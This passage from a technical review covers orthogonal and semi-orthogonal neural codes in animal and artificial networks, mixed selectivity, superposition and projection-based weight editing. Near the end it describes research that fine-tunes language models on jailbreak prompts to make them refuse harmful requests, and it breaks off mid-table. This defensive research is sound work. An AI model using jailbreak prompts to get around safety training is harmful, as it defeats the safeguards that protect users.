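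Before the cue, the possible colours of each square formed a ring in prefrontal activity, and the two rings lay in perpendicular planes. After the cue, the planes for a selected upper square and a selected lower square were parallel. The rings were also aligned, with red in one matching red in the other, so a single readout could report the colour of either square. Information about the unselected colour remained, but its rings did not line up in this way. As in the transfer from preparation to movement, an item leaves its separate subspace when behaviour depends on it.

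Piwek and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks of 200 units each to output the cued colour, without specifying how to represent it, and the same geometry appeared. The average alignment index between the two planes rose from 0.26 before the cue to 0.63 after it. The angle between the planes fell from about 90 degrees to about 6, but the researchers measured it after reducing the activity to three dimensions, where even perpendicular planes share a line. The index of 0.26 is therefore a better measure of how much the planes overlapped before the cue, and it indicates a modest overlap.

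The networks may not have needed training to produce the perpendicular planes. The two colours entered each network through separate inputs, and random connections from separate inputs to 200 units typically point about 86 degrees apart before any training. The parallel planes are stronger evidence of learning.

The planes became parallel only when the networks had to remember the selected colour for several time steps before answering. Networks that answered immediately also had to report either item through the same output, so the need for a common readout can't fully explain the parallel planes. Piwek and colleagues suggested that the parallel arrangement makes the memory more robust during the delay.

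The networks also reached this arrangement differently from the monkeys. They rotated one of the two planes and barely moved the other, whereas the monkeys' prefrontal cortex represented each item in a different subspace after the cue than before it. Training a network to reduce error can therefore reproduce the result of selection in monkeys without using the same transformation.

### Distractors that stay in view

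The experiments on sequences and selection had no distractors during the delay. Xu (2024) added them in *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams*. Fourteen participants in an MRI scanner remembered a picture of a bike, couch, hanger or shoe. During the delay, they saw either a blank screen or a series of pictures of another type of object. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, so each entry in the activity vector was the signal from a small patch of cortex rather than from a single neuron.

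Xu trained a decoder to tell remembered bikes from remembered hangers while couches were the distractors, then tested it with shoes as the distractors. Accuracy dropped in visual areas but did not reliably drop in higher parietal areas, towards the top and back of the brain. The decoder had not trained on any trials with shoes, so it could not have learned to cancel their effect. Changing the distractor must therefore have shifted parietal activity very little along the direction that the decoder used. In a second experiment, participants remembered two objects shown at the same place, and both parietal and object-processing areas had orthogonal codes for the two objects.

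Participants were right 94% of the time both with and without distractors, so the mixing of target and distractor in visual areas did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The response may have relied on parietal cortex, or the task may have tolerated some mixing. Because accuracy was the same in both conditions, the experiment cannot show that the parietal arrangement prevented errors.

Monkeys can also ignore a distractor whose code is not orthogonal to the target's. In *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025) trained two monkeys to find a target among eight items. In some displays, one item stood out by its colour but was never the target. The monkeys looked at it first on about 1.5% of trials, compared with the 12.5% expected from random search. They found the target faster when this distractor was present, as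 though they had one fewer item to search.

The researchers recorded 534 units in the frontal eye fields and 598 in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in attention and gaze. They searched for two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, one for the target's location and one for the distractor's. In the frontal eye fields, each subspace captured more than 80% of the variance for its own item's location, but also 17% or 18% of the variance for the other's. In LIP, each captured 12% or 13% of the other's variance. Decoders could recover either item's location from this shared activity, so it was not just noise.

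These figures show that the two codes are not completely separate, though they may still be largely separate. Two unrelated five-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 17% if activity were spread evenly over about 29 dimensions, so the overlap alone does not show that cortex actively aligns the two codes. The researchers also found dimensions that carried one location while capturing less than 1% of the other's variance. A decoder using only those dimensions could recover the target's location with almost no contamination.

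Suppression may have helped too. Neurons in the frontal eye fields responded 10.6% less to the distractor that stood out than to other distractors, and their responses to both kinds were weaker on trials when the monkeys found the target quickly. In the formula above, suppression shrinks $s$ without changing $\theta$, so a 10.6% smaller response reduces the interference by only 10.6%. That is too little to explain why the monkeys almost never looked at the distractor that stood out. They may have looked at whichever location had the strongest signal, which would not require orthogonal codes.

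The purpose of the task may explain some of the difference between these results. A monkey that has to reproduce a sequence needs every item later. In visual search, target and distractor compete for a single eye movement within about a fifth of a second, and comparing their priority requires a common scale. Sapountzis and colleagues interpreted the shared subspace as a common basis for such a priority map. In Xu's experiment, participants had no reason to compare the remembered object with the distractors. This explanation fits the results but was formed after they were known, and the experiments also differed in species, recording method and the kind of information they tested.

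### Whether separation reduces errors

The evidence links good performance more firmly to the presence of information in these subspaces than to the angle between them. For instance, Tang and colleagues found that the memory and motor-preparation subspaces were both relevant to behaviour. This suggests that monkeys use the information in each subspace, but not that keeping the subspaces apart protects that information.

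Working memory improves with age, so development offers another way to look for a link. In *Longitudinal measures of monkey brain structure and activity through adolescence*, Zhu, Garin and colleagues (2025) followed eight monkeys as they matured, recording 2,131 prefrontal neurons. The monkeys' eye movements to remembered locations became more precise, including when the task had a distractor. Comparisons with monkeys of other ages showed that practice alone could not explain the improvement.

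Over the same period, individual neurons did not become more selective for location, but their activity became less variable and its dimensionality increased. More dimensions could leave more room for separate codes, but this measure describes how varied each neuron's activity is over time, not the angle between a memory and a distractor. Many other things also changed as the monkeys grew up. For example, the fitted curve for neurons' baseline firing rate, which does not measure orthogonality, had a correlation of −0.997 with the curve for imprecision.

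*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes animals that had to remember tones. Greater overlap between subspaces in medial prefrontal cortex, measured by smaller angles between the directions that classifiers used, correlated with more accurate behaviour. There was no such correlation in posterior parietal cortex. Overlap can help when a task reuses the same operation, because complete separation makes it harder to generalise.

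To test whether orthogonality itself prevents errors, researchers would have to compare trials in which the memory is equally strong but the angle between the memory and the new input differs. If a new stimulus shifts activity by 10 units, the memory shifts by 0 units at 90 degrees, 1.7 units at 80 degrees and 5 units at 60 degrees. Interference should therefore bias the animal's answers in a direction set by the new stimulus, and bias them more when the angle is smaller. If the memory has merely faded, the answers should scatter more widely, whatever the new stimulus was.

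## Mixed selectivity and the trade-off between separation and generalisation

Orthogonal codes prevent interference, but they also block useful transfer. Suppose a monkey's neurons encode the value of an option on its left along one direction and the value of an option on its right along a perpendicular direction. A downstream neuron that has learned to respond to values on the left will not respond to values on the right, so the monkey has to learn about each side separately.

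How far cortex can achieve both separation and generalisation depends on how its neurons combine variables. Many neurons in prefrontal cortex and related areas have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables. The mixing is linear if the firing rate is a sum of separate contributions from each variable. For example, a neuron might fire 5 extra spikes for anything red, 3 for anything square, and therefore 8 for a red square. The mixing is nonlinear if the rate is not such a sum, as with a neuron that fires only for red squares.

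*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews evidence that populations of neurons with mixed selectivity can still encode several variables along nearly orthogonal directions.

### Two variables and three neurons

Suppose two variables, $a$ and $b$, can each be +1 or −1, and two neurons' firing rates, measured relative to their averages, follow $a$ and $b$ respectively. The four combinations of values then lie at the corners of a square, and a weighted sum of the two rates with a threshold can recover either variable.

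No weighted sum of these two neurons' activity can be used to tell whether $a$ differs from $b$, which is the exclusive or (XOR) problem in computer science. The sum $w_1a+w_2b+c$ would have to be positive for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and negative for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding the two positive cases gives $2c>0$, which contradicts the $2c<0$ obtained by adding the two negative cases.

A third neuron that follows $a+b$ would not help, because any readout of it is just another weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. A neuron that follows the product $ab$ solves the problem by itself, because its rate is −1 whenever the variables differ. The four activity patterns are now (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). They form the corners of a tetrahedron instead of lying in a plane, so a flat surface can separate any group of corners from the rest. The gain is much larger with more variables. When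 neurons encode ten two-valued variables, their activity spans at most 10 dimensions if they are linear, but up to 1,023 if they are nonlinear.

The cost appears when a reader learns from only some of the conditions. Let $g$ be the strength of the product neuron, so that the activity pattern is $(a,\,b,\,g\,ab)$, and suppose that a downstream neuron learns to read $a$ while $b$ is always +1. The patterns it receives differ along (1, 0, $g$). If it uses that direction as its weights, its input is

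$$a+g^2ab=a(1+g^2b)$$

This equals $(1+g^2)a$ when $b$ is +1, but $(1-g^2)a$ when $b$ is −1.

| Strength of the product neuron, $g$ | Angle between the directions for $a$ at $b=+1$ and $b=-1$ | Signal at $b=-1$, as a share of the signal at $b=+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.5 | 53° | 60% |
| 1 | 90° | 0% |
| 2 | 127° | −60% |

At $g=1$ the readout learns nothing it can use in the new condition, and at $g=2$ it gives the opposite of the correct answer. The population still carries $a$ in both cases. A readout trained on all four conditions would learn the weights (1, 0, 0) and make no mistakes, so the failure affects only generalisation from training on some of the conditions. At $g=0.5$ the readout transfers fairly well, and the third neuron still signals whether $a$ and $b$ differ, though less strongly.

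### Mixing and mistakes

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues measured how much of this extra dimensionality prefrontal cortex has. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The animals then either judged whether a second sequence matched or looked at the remembered objects in turn. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

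To estimate dimensionality, the researchers counted how many ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear classifier could reproduce, then took the base-2 logarithm of that count. There are $2^{24}$ possible divisions, so the maximum dimensionality is 24. The estimate reached this maximum during the delay after the second object. It stayed below 8 for a simulated population in which each neuron encoded only one variable.

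The figure of 24 is partly an extrapolation. To study populations larger than the recorded one, the researchers made extra neurons by reassigning recorded responses to different objects. They checked that this did not create dimensions artificially, but the method relies on unrecorded neurons resembling the recorded ones.

When the monkeys made mistakes in recalling the sequence, dimensionality fell. Classifiers could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials, so the neural activity still contained information about what the animal had seen. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part instead.

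The result fits the idea that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixture to turn a memory into the right response, but it is only a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues also argued that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to influences outside the experimenter's control. A lapse of attention could therefore disturb the mixture and independently cause the mistake.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found a similar pattern in mice performing an XOR task, in which the correct turn depended on the combination of a sample cue and a test cue. In retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in primary visual cortex.

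### Testing a readout on conditions it has not seen

Measures of dimensionality count what a decoder could learn if it were trained on every condition. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, also measured how well a decoder transfers to new conditions. They trained a linear decoder to report a variable in some conditions and tested it in others, for example training on $a$ at $b=+1$ and testing at $b=-1$. They call its accuracy in the untrained conditions cross-condition generalisation performance. Ordinary decoder tests hold back some trials but train on every condition, so they would miss the failure in the table above.

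Two monkeys learned whether to release or keep holding a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward when they responded correctly. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response and the reward for each image changed without warning. The monkeys had learned that there were two sets of rules, or contexts. Once they had discovered the change with one or more images, they responded to the others with above-chance accuracy without relearning them.

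The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and in two areas of prefrontal cortex. Just before a new image appeared, decoders for the current context and for whether the previous trial had brought a reward both generalised to unseen conditions in all three areas. Most of the other divisions were decodable, but very few generalised.

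If the neurons had encoded context, reward and action by simple addition, the eight patterns would have formed the corners of a box. The researchers simulated boxes that matched the generalisation they had measured. In every simulation, the average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions was lower than in the recordings. The recorded patterns were therefore closer to a distorted box, similar to the case of $g=0.5$. The distortion is large enough to make combinations readable but small enough for the main variables to transfer.

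The shape also changed within a trial. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still read context from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but generalisation to unseen conditions fell to chance. High accuracy from an ordinary decoder is therefore poor evidence that a readout will work in a new situation, and the same is true of probes trained on language models.

Generalisation for context was lower on error trials in all three areas, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and about 7 in each prefrontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which did not fall significantly. Decoding accuracy still fell by 5 to 7 points on average, but these estimates were much less certain. In prefrontal cortex the two declines were almost the same size. The data link errors to a weaker code for context but do not show convincingly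 that the geometry changed while the amount of information stayed the same.

Artificial networks can develop this geometry through training. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8, with one output for whether the digit was odd or even and another for whether it was greater than 4. Linear decoders could recover almost any of the 35 ways to split the digits into two equal groups from the last hidden layer, but only the decoders for the two splits used to train the network generalised to digits left out of the decoders' own training.

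### Values on the left and right

Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied a choice that calls for both separation and transfer. Six monkeys saw two gambles, one after the other on opposite sides of a screen, and then chose one by looking at it. To choose well, the brain has to bind each value to its side. It would also help to apply the same knowledge of what makes a gamble good to both sides.

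The three-neuron example shows why binding needs nonlinear mixing. Let $a$ be the value of an offer (+1 for high, −1 for low) and $b$ its side (+1 for left, −1 for right), and suppose that the responses to two offers add up. A high offer on the left and a low one on the right give

$$(1,1,g)+(-1,-1,g)=(0,0,2g)$$

When the offers swap sides, the total change in activity is $(0,0,-2g)$. If $g=0$, the two situations produce identical activity, so no decoder could determine which side to choose. Any other value of $g$ distinguishes them, and noise is less likely to cause confusion when $g$ is larger in magnitude. Johnston and colleagues derived the general result that the rate of binding errors depends only on the nonlinear part of the code, while generalisation from one side to the other improves with the linear part and worsens with the nonlinear part.

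Johnston and colleagues recorded 929 neurons in five brain regions that respond to reward. In every region, the directions encoding the values of left and right offers were less correlated than noise alone could explain, but they were still positively correlated everywhere except the posterior cingulate cortex. The researchers call these intermediate arrangements semi-orthogonal. From the measured distances between patterns, they predicted fewer generalisation errors than chance in all five regions. They also predicted fewer binding errors than chance in every region except the ventral striatum, which lies beneath the cortex. A decoder trained on left offers and tested on right ones performed almost exactly as predicted.

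The evidence that binding errors occur in the brain is weaker. The researchers trained decoders to identify which side had the better offer, using only trials in which the monkey chose that offer, then tested them on trials in which it chose the worse one. The signal for the better side was weaker on the test trials in orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, but not in a third area. Only two recording sessions came from the posterior cingulate. In the training trials, the better side was also always the side the monkey was about to look at, so a signal for the coming eye movement could explain the result without any confusion about values.

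Once the second offer appeared, neurons encoded the value of the first in an orthogonal direction, much as mouse auditory cortex separates a remembered sound from a new one. Johnston and colleagues had not expected full orthogonality here, because partial overlap has advantages. They suggested that full orthogonality might help the brain compare the two values.

Human hippocampal neurons may make a similar compromise between separation and generalisation when they represent the positions of different individuals. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons while 21 patients used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. Many neurons tracked the positions of both the player and the prey. The ten main dimensions of the neural map for the player captured 71% of that map's variance,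 but only 12% of the variance in the map for the prey that the player was chasing. Linear decoders trained on the position of one still worked for the other.

The maps are probably less separate than those figures suggest. The similarity between the maps for the player and the chased prey averaged 0.13, but noise would have limited even identical maps to about 0.22, so the measured similarity was more than half of the maximum possible. For the ignored prey, the similarity was 0.04 out of a possible 0.21.

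### Separate tasks with shared parts

Similar choices arise when one brain has to perform several tasks. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) showed 32 people pictures of trees and asked them to decide whether to plant each one. The right answer depended on branch density in one context and leaf density in the other.

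The researchers first trained artificial networks on a simplified version of the task. Networks that started with strong connections learned up to ten times faster. Their hidden units kept both features in both contexts, in a high-dimensional mixture that stayed close to its random starting point, and most of the useful learning took place in the readout. Researchers call this lazy learning. Networks that started with weak connections showed rich learning, in which the hidden units reorganised to suppress the irrelevant feature in each context and place the two relevant features on perpendicular axes. These networks coped better with noisy inputs and needed only three of their six main components to perform at their best, while the lazy networks needed eight of nine.

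In brain scans taken during the tree task, activity in parts of frontal and parietal cortex matched the perpendicular arrangement, while activity in early visual cortex mostly reflected branch density in both contexts. Participants whose brain activity was closer to the perpendicular arrangement followed the correct rule more closely in each context. These rank correlations, between 0.27 and 0.38, link separation to behaviour but do not show which causes which.

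The rich networks avoided interference largely by using separate units for each context, which produced much of their orthogonality. About 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context, because the signal for the other context switched them off. Removing these units reduced accuracy to about 70%, while removing the units active in both contexts did not reduce it. The brain scans can't show whether people's neurons are also divided by context, because each measurement combines the activity of many cells.

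Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The perpendicular arrangement was clear in one animal, but the other's neurons responded mainly to a single feature. In December 2022, the team corrected the monkey figures, where they had swapped the labels for colour and motion. The swap does not change the angle between the axes.

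These low-dimensional codes seem to conflict with the high dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found. Flesch and colleagues proposed that the task determines which kind of code is useful. Every tree in their experiment was new but followed the same pattern, so the participants had to generalise. Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys repeatedly saw a few unrelated objects and had little to generalise. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the need for generalisation.

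If two tasks share a step, using separate subspaces for each task would prevent the animal from reusing what it has learned. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three tasks built from related parts. The same subspaces carried the relevant information in more than one task, but each task used them differently. *Cognitive Control*, a 2024 review, reports that in macaque tasks with shared components, such as sorting by colour or making the same type of response, the shared subspaces generalised best in lateral prefrontal cortex.

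Trained networks also group tasks by what the tasks have in common. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks each learned five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of them and a nearly orthogonal subspace for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one at a time.

Sharing can also hinder an animal when the rules change. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded premotor neurons in three monkeys learning which of two buttons to press for each new image in a series. A decoder trained on the monkeys' decisions with the first pair of images also worked for later pairs. The decision subspace was nearly perpendicular to the image subspace, at about 81 degrees in a typical session, so new images could change the activity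 without disturbing the code for the decision.

Two of the monkeys then had to reverse the buttons for the first pair. The movements were the same, but the animals did not reuse the earlier decision pattern, and they learned more slowly than the first time. Across conditions, the monkeys learned faster when they reused more of the pattern, and the amount of reuse accounted for just under half of the variation in learning speed. This relationship is based on nine points per animal, three of them from the reversal, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the reversal and the other conditions.

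Shared subspaces also depend on what the animal is doing. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found a memory subspace in animals remembering tones, but the subspace did not appear when the same animals heard the tones passively.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Individual units in language models also respond to many apparently unrelated things. Researchers often attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or the current word being inside a quotation. Superposition can work because few features are active at any one time.

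A neuron that responds to many variables can therefore have two very different explanations. Nonlinear mixed selectivity expands a few variables into many dimensions, as when $a$ and $b$ become three dimensions. Superposition compresses many features into fewer dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but each active feature then adds −0.5 to the reading of each of the others. This overlap is interference, whereas the product neuron's response to combinations is useful information.

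Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity also differ when variables occur together. If features add linearly in superposition, the activity for two features is the sum of the activity for each alone, whereas nonlinear mixed selectivity is by definition not additive. Both can occur in the same system, since a network could compute the combination $ab$ and then store it in superposition with thousands of other features. Cortex may also use superposition without experimenters noticing, because they cannot tell from a task with two or three variables how many others the same neurons encode.

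The Welch bound gives the least overlap that superposition requires. For $m$ feature directions in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ greater than $d$, the mean squared cosine between different features satisfies

$$\text{mean of }\cos^2\theta_{ij}\;\ge\;\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}$$

The bound follows from the $m\times m$ matrix of cosines between all pairs of features, which has ones on the diagonal. This matrix has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to $m$. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least $m^2/d$ and reaches that minimum when there are $d$ equal nonzero eigenvalues. Subtracting the $m$ diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, $m(m-1)$, gives the bound.

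For 65,536 features in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, the bound is about 0.00042, which corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.0205. If 20 other features are active at unit strength with random signs, their squared contributions add up, and the noise in any one reading is $\sqrt{20}\times0.0205$, or about 0.09. A reader that only has to distinguish 0 from 1 can tolerate that. With 500 active features, the noise rises to 0.46 and many readings become unreliable. Noise also grows faster if the signs are not random, and 20 contributions of 0.0205 with the same sign add up to 0.41.

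Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of only 0.0208, so even the best arrangement barely reduces the average overlap. Rearranging the features can still change which of them interfere. If a model divides its dimensions into 16 orthogonal blocks of 144, each with 4,096 features, then features in different blocks no longer interfere, but the typical cosine within a block rises to 0.082. The mean squared cosine over all pairs stays exactly the same.

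If the 20 active features lie in other blocks, they add no noise to the reading of a feature, but if they all share that feature's block, they add about 0.37. The arrangement therefore helps only if features that are often active together lie in different blocks. Engineers make a similar choice about which features should interfere with each other when they add a training penalty on overlap between particular features.

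Learning to predict accurately does not necessarily produce such separation. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* compared mice with artificial networks, including transformers, that learned to predict the next sensory input in the same task. In the mice, activity became orthogonal for places that looked the same but belonged to different hidden states of the task. The transformers predicted well but did not separate those states in this way unless their training explicitly rewarded it. Accurate prediction requires separation only along the directions that affect the output.

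## Learning something new without disturbing what is already stored

Orthogonal activity can protect a memory from new input, but learning also changes the connections between neurons, and many behaviours depend on the same connections. Artificial networks trained on a second task often lose the ability to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The readout equation $y=Wx$ shows why. Suppose the output for a new input, $x_{\text{new}}$, is too small by $e$. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, adds $\eta\,e\,x_{\text{new}}^{\top}$ to the weights, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An old input, $x_{\text{old}}$, passes through the same weights, so its output changes by

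$$\eta\,e\,\left(x_{\text{new}}^{\top}x_{\text{old}}\right)$$

If the old and new inputs both have a length of 1 and are 45 degrees apart, the output for the old input changes by 71% as much as the output for the new one. If the inputs are perpendicular, the output for the old input stays the same.

### Changing the plan and keeping the connections

One way to avoid this damage is to leave the weights alone and change the activity that passes through them. Perich, Gallego and Miller (2018) proposed in *A Neural Population Mechanism for Rapid Learning* that motor cortex does this when behaviour has to change quickly. They recorded hundreds of neurons in premotor cortex and M1 while monkeys adapted to disturbances of their reaches. As the monkeys learned, planning activity in premotor cortex changed along directions that were null for M1, while the relationship between the potent directions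 and M1 activity stayed the same.

Premotor cortex could therefore revise a plan without immediately affecting M1, then send the revised plan through the existing connections. The old plans would still work because the connections they rely on had not changed.

The evidence for unchanged connections is statistical. *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* accepts that stable relationships between neurons rule out large changes in their connections, but proposes that small, coordinated changes could be enough for rapid learning. Perich (2017), in *The Roles of Primary Motor and Dorsal Premotor Cortex in Motor Adaptation*, suggested that the cerebellum might help to modify the new plans. If synapses change there instead, the problem of interference moves to the cerebellum.

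### A shift that may index a memory

Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, looked for traces of learning separate from the movement itself. Two monkeys reached for 12 targets while holding a robotic device. For one target, the device applied a "curl field", a sideways force proportional to the hand's speed, and the monkeys learned to push against it. Their reaches to nearby targets also changed, but their reaches to distant targets did not. O'Shea explained that this difference let the researchers separate activity related to the changed movements from activity related to the memory.

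Preparatory activity in a two-dimensional subspace predicted the hand's initial force. In this subspace, the pattern for the trained target moved towards the pattern for a neighbouring target, as if the monkey were aiming against the field. Patterns for nearby targets moved similarly.

Preparatory activity shifted along a direction orthogonal to this subspace by about the same amount for all the targets, including the distant ones. When the researchers switched the field off, activity in the force-predictive subspace gradually returned to normal, but most of the uniform shift remained. The monkeys then relearned the field faster than they had first learned it. Neither random pushes of similar strength nor learning to compensate for rotated visual feedback produced the shift.

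The shift was orthogonal to the force-predictive subspace partly because the researchers subtracted any part of the shift that lay in that subspace. They report that this part was consistently small.

Different fields produced different shifts. The shifts were nearly perpendicular for targets 90 degrees apart, and nearly opposite for opposite fields at the same target. When the researchers applied opposite fields to targets 30 degrees apart, the shifts were 127 degrees apart in one monkey and 128 in the other. Learning both fields together took more than 400 trials, compared with fewer than 200 for one field alone. Opposite fields at the same target were impossible to learn together when they came in random order.

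Sun and colleagues proposed that each shift acts as an index that keeps one motor memory separate from others. The angles fit this idea but do not establish that the shifts prevent interference. Neighbouring targets require similar movements, and this similarity could cause both the slow learning and the opposing shifts. In one monkey, larger shifts correlated with slower learning ($R^2=0.72$), which is consistent with relearning being faster when activity has less distance to travel. But the researchers did not remove a shift to see whether relearning slowed.

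Jae-Hyun Kim, Kayvon Daie and Nuo Li found similar evidence on a longer timescale by following learned licking movements in mice over much of the animals' lives (abstract reproduced in Carboncopies, 2025). Motor cortex stored the movements together with the context in which the mice had learned them, which protected old memories when the animals learned new tasks.

### A trace that remains during an old task

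Sun and colleagues could not test whether the shifted activity was better suited to the curl field, because they did not know the true readout. A brain-computer interface makes such a test possible. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, had three monkeys control a cursor with a familiar mapping, learn a new one, and then return to the familiar mapping. The researchers could then calculate where activity from the final block would have moved the cursor under the new mapping.

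On average, the activity suited the new mapping better than it had before learning. This change, called a memory trace, was positive for 218 of 344 targets across 43 sessions. It tended to be larger where the monkeys had learned more, though one of the three animals showed no significant trace overall. For targets with a positive trace, most of the trace lay in the null space of the familiar mapping, where it did not affect the cursor.

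Performance with the old mapping did not always recover fully. For 296 targets, the monkeys were slower in the final block than in the first, perhaps because they were tired or no longer thirsty. But the trace was larger for the 48 targets on which they were faster, which is evidence against a trade-off between remembering the new mapping and using the old one.

Such a trace does not require a special mechanism to protect memories. Suppose the familiar mapping weights two neurons by (1, 0), the new one weights them by (0.6, 0.8), and the target output is always 10. Suppose also that learning makes the smallest change that corrects the current error.

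| Stage | Activity | Output under the familiar mapping | Output under the new mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 |
| After learning the new mapping | (12.4, 3.2) | 12.4 | 10 |
| After returning to the familiar mapping | (10, 3.2) | 10 | 8.56 |

The second neuron's activity stays at 3.2 because it causes no error under the familiar mapping. The output under the new mapping is therefore 2.56 higher than before learning, and this trace lies entirely in the familiar mapping's null space. Activity also returns by a different route. The angle between the change during learning and the change on return is about 127 degrees, whereas simple unlearning would produce 180 degrees. Losey and colleagues likewise found that the monkeys' activity did not retrace its path.

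The trace could still be useful, because the monkeys would start closer to the right activity if they used the new mapping again. The researchers did not test whether this made relearning faster, and they followed the trace for only about an hour.

### Weight changes that leave old outputs the same

The cortical recordings show changes in activity, from which changes in synapses can only be inferred. In an artificial network, engineers can constrain the weights directly. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the inputs that a layer receives during the behaviours to be preserved, and let $D$ be a change to its weights. If $DX=0$, then

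$$(W+D)X=WX+DX=WX$$

and all the stored outputs stay the same. Each row of $D$ has to be perpendicular to every stored input. An engineer can turn any proposed change $G$ into one that meets this condition by setting $D=GP$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the directions perpendicular to the stored inputs, so that $PX=0$.

For example, the weights $W=(3\;\;1)$ map the stored input (1, 1) to 4 and a new input (1, 0) to 3, but the new output should be 5. Adding (2, 0) to the weights corrects the new output but raises the stored one to 6. Adding (2, −2) instead gives the weights (5, −1), which produce 5 for the new input and still 4 for the stored one.

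The protected change is about 1.4 times as long as the unprotected one, because it can use only the part of the new input that is perpendicular to the stored input. In general, its length grows as $1/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. If the inputs point in the same direction, no protected change can work.

An input missing from $X$ is not protected. The input (0, 1) originally produced an output of 1. The first change would have kept that output, but the protected change turns it into −1. Adding (0, 1) to the stored inputs would protect it too, but the stored inputs would then span the whole plane, so the only change satisfying $DX=0$ would be zero and the network could learn nothing.

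The same conflict occurs in larger spaces. If stored inputs span 4,000 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions, a random new input has only 2.3% of its squared length, or about 15% of its length, in the remaining 96. A change that leaves the stored responses intact would have to be about 6.5 times as long as an unconstrained one.

In practice, the inputs to a large model may leave no direction completely unused. An engineer can still allow changes along directions that the stored inputs barely use. If the mean squared activity along each of these directions is at most $\lambda$, then

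$$\text{mean of }\lVert Dx\rVert^2\le\lambda\lVert D\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert D\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $D$. A small $\lambda$ limits the disturbance, but a longer change increases it.

If a layer's outputs for the stored inputs stay exactly the same, everything calculated from them does too, even through nonlinear layers. If the outputs change slightly, later layers can amplify the difference or push a unit past its threshold. For example, if two possible next tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.95, raising the second score by 0.1 relative to the first is enough to reverse their order.

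Nonlinearity also limits which other inputs are protected. In a linear network, protecting (1, −1) also protects its opposite, (−1, 1). But if an earlier layer replaces negative values with zero, the edited layer receives (1, 0) from the first input and (0, 1) from the second. A weight change of (0, 5) then leaves the first output unchanged but raises the second by 5.

The uniform shift that Sun and colleagues found might give the brain an unused direction of activity. If learning adds a shift $s$ that is perpendicular to all the old activity, a change in synaptic weights that depends only on $s$ would correct the new movement without altering old ones. But the shift persisted after the monkeys returned to normal reaching, so other activity would then have to cancel its effect.

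### Editing facts and adding refusals

AlphaEdit, a method introduced in 2024, uses this projection to edit facts stored in a language model. Changing the weights to correct one fact can disrupt others, especially after many edits. The method collects a layer's inputs for a large sample of facts that should stay the same, and finds directions in which those inputs are close to zero. It then projects each edit onto those directions before adding it to the weights. The protection is approximate because the inputs are not exactly zero in those directions, and it depends on how well the sample represents everything else stored in the model.

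Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, studied a different change, making a model refuse harmful requests. They further trained (fine-tuned) models on about 4,000 pairs of jailbreaks and safe responses, where a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a matrix of limited rank to each. For LoRA, they mostly used a rank of 8, so each added matrix could respond to only eight input directions.

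The table gives the share of WildJailbreak prompts that produced unsafe responses, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model and training | Unsafe responses (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
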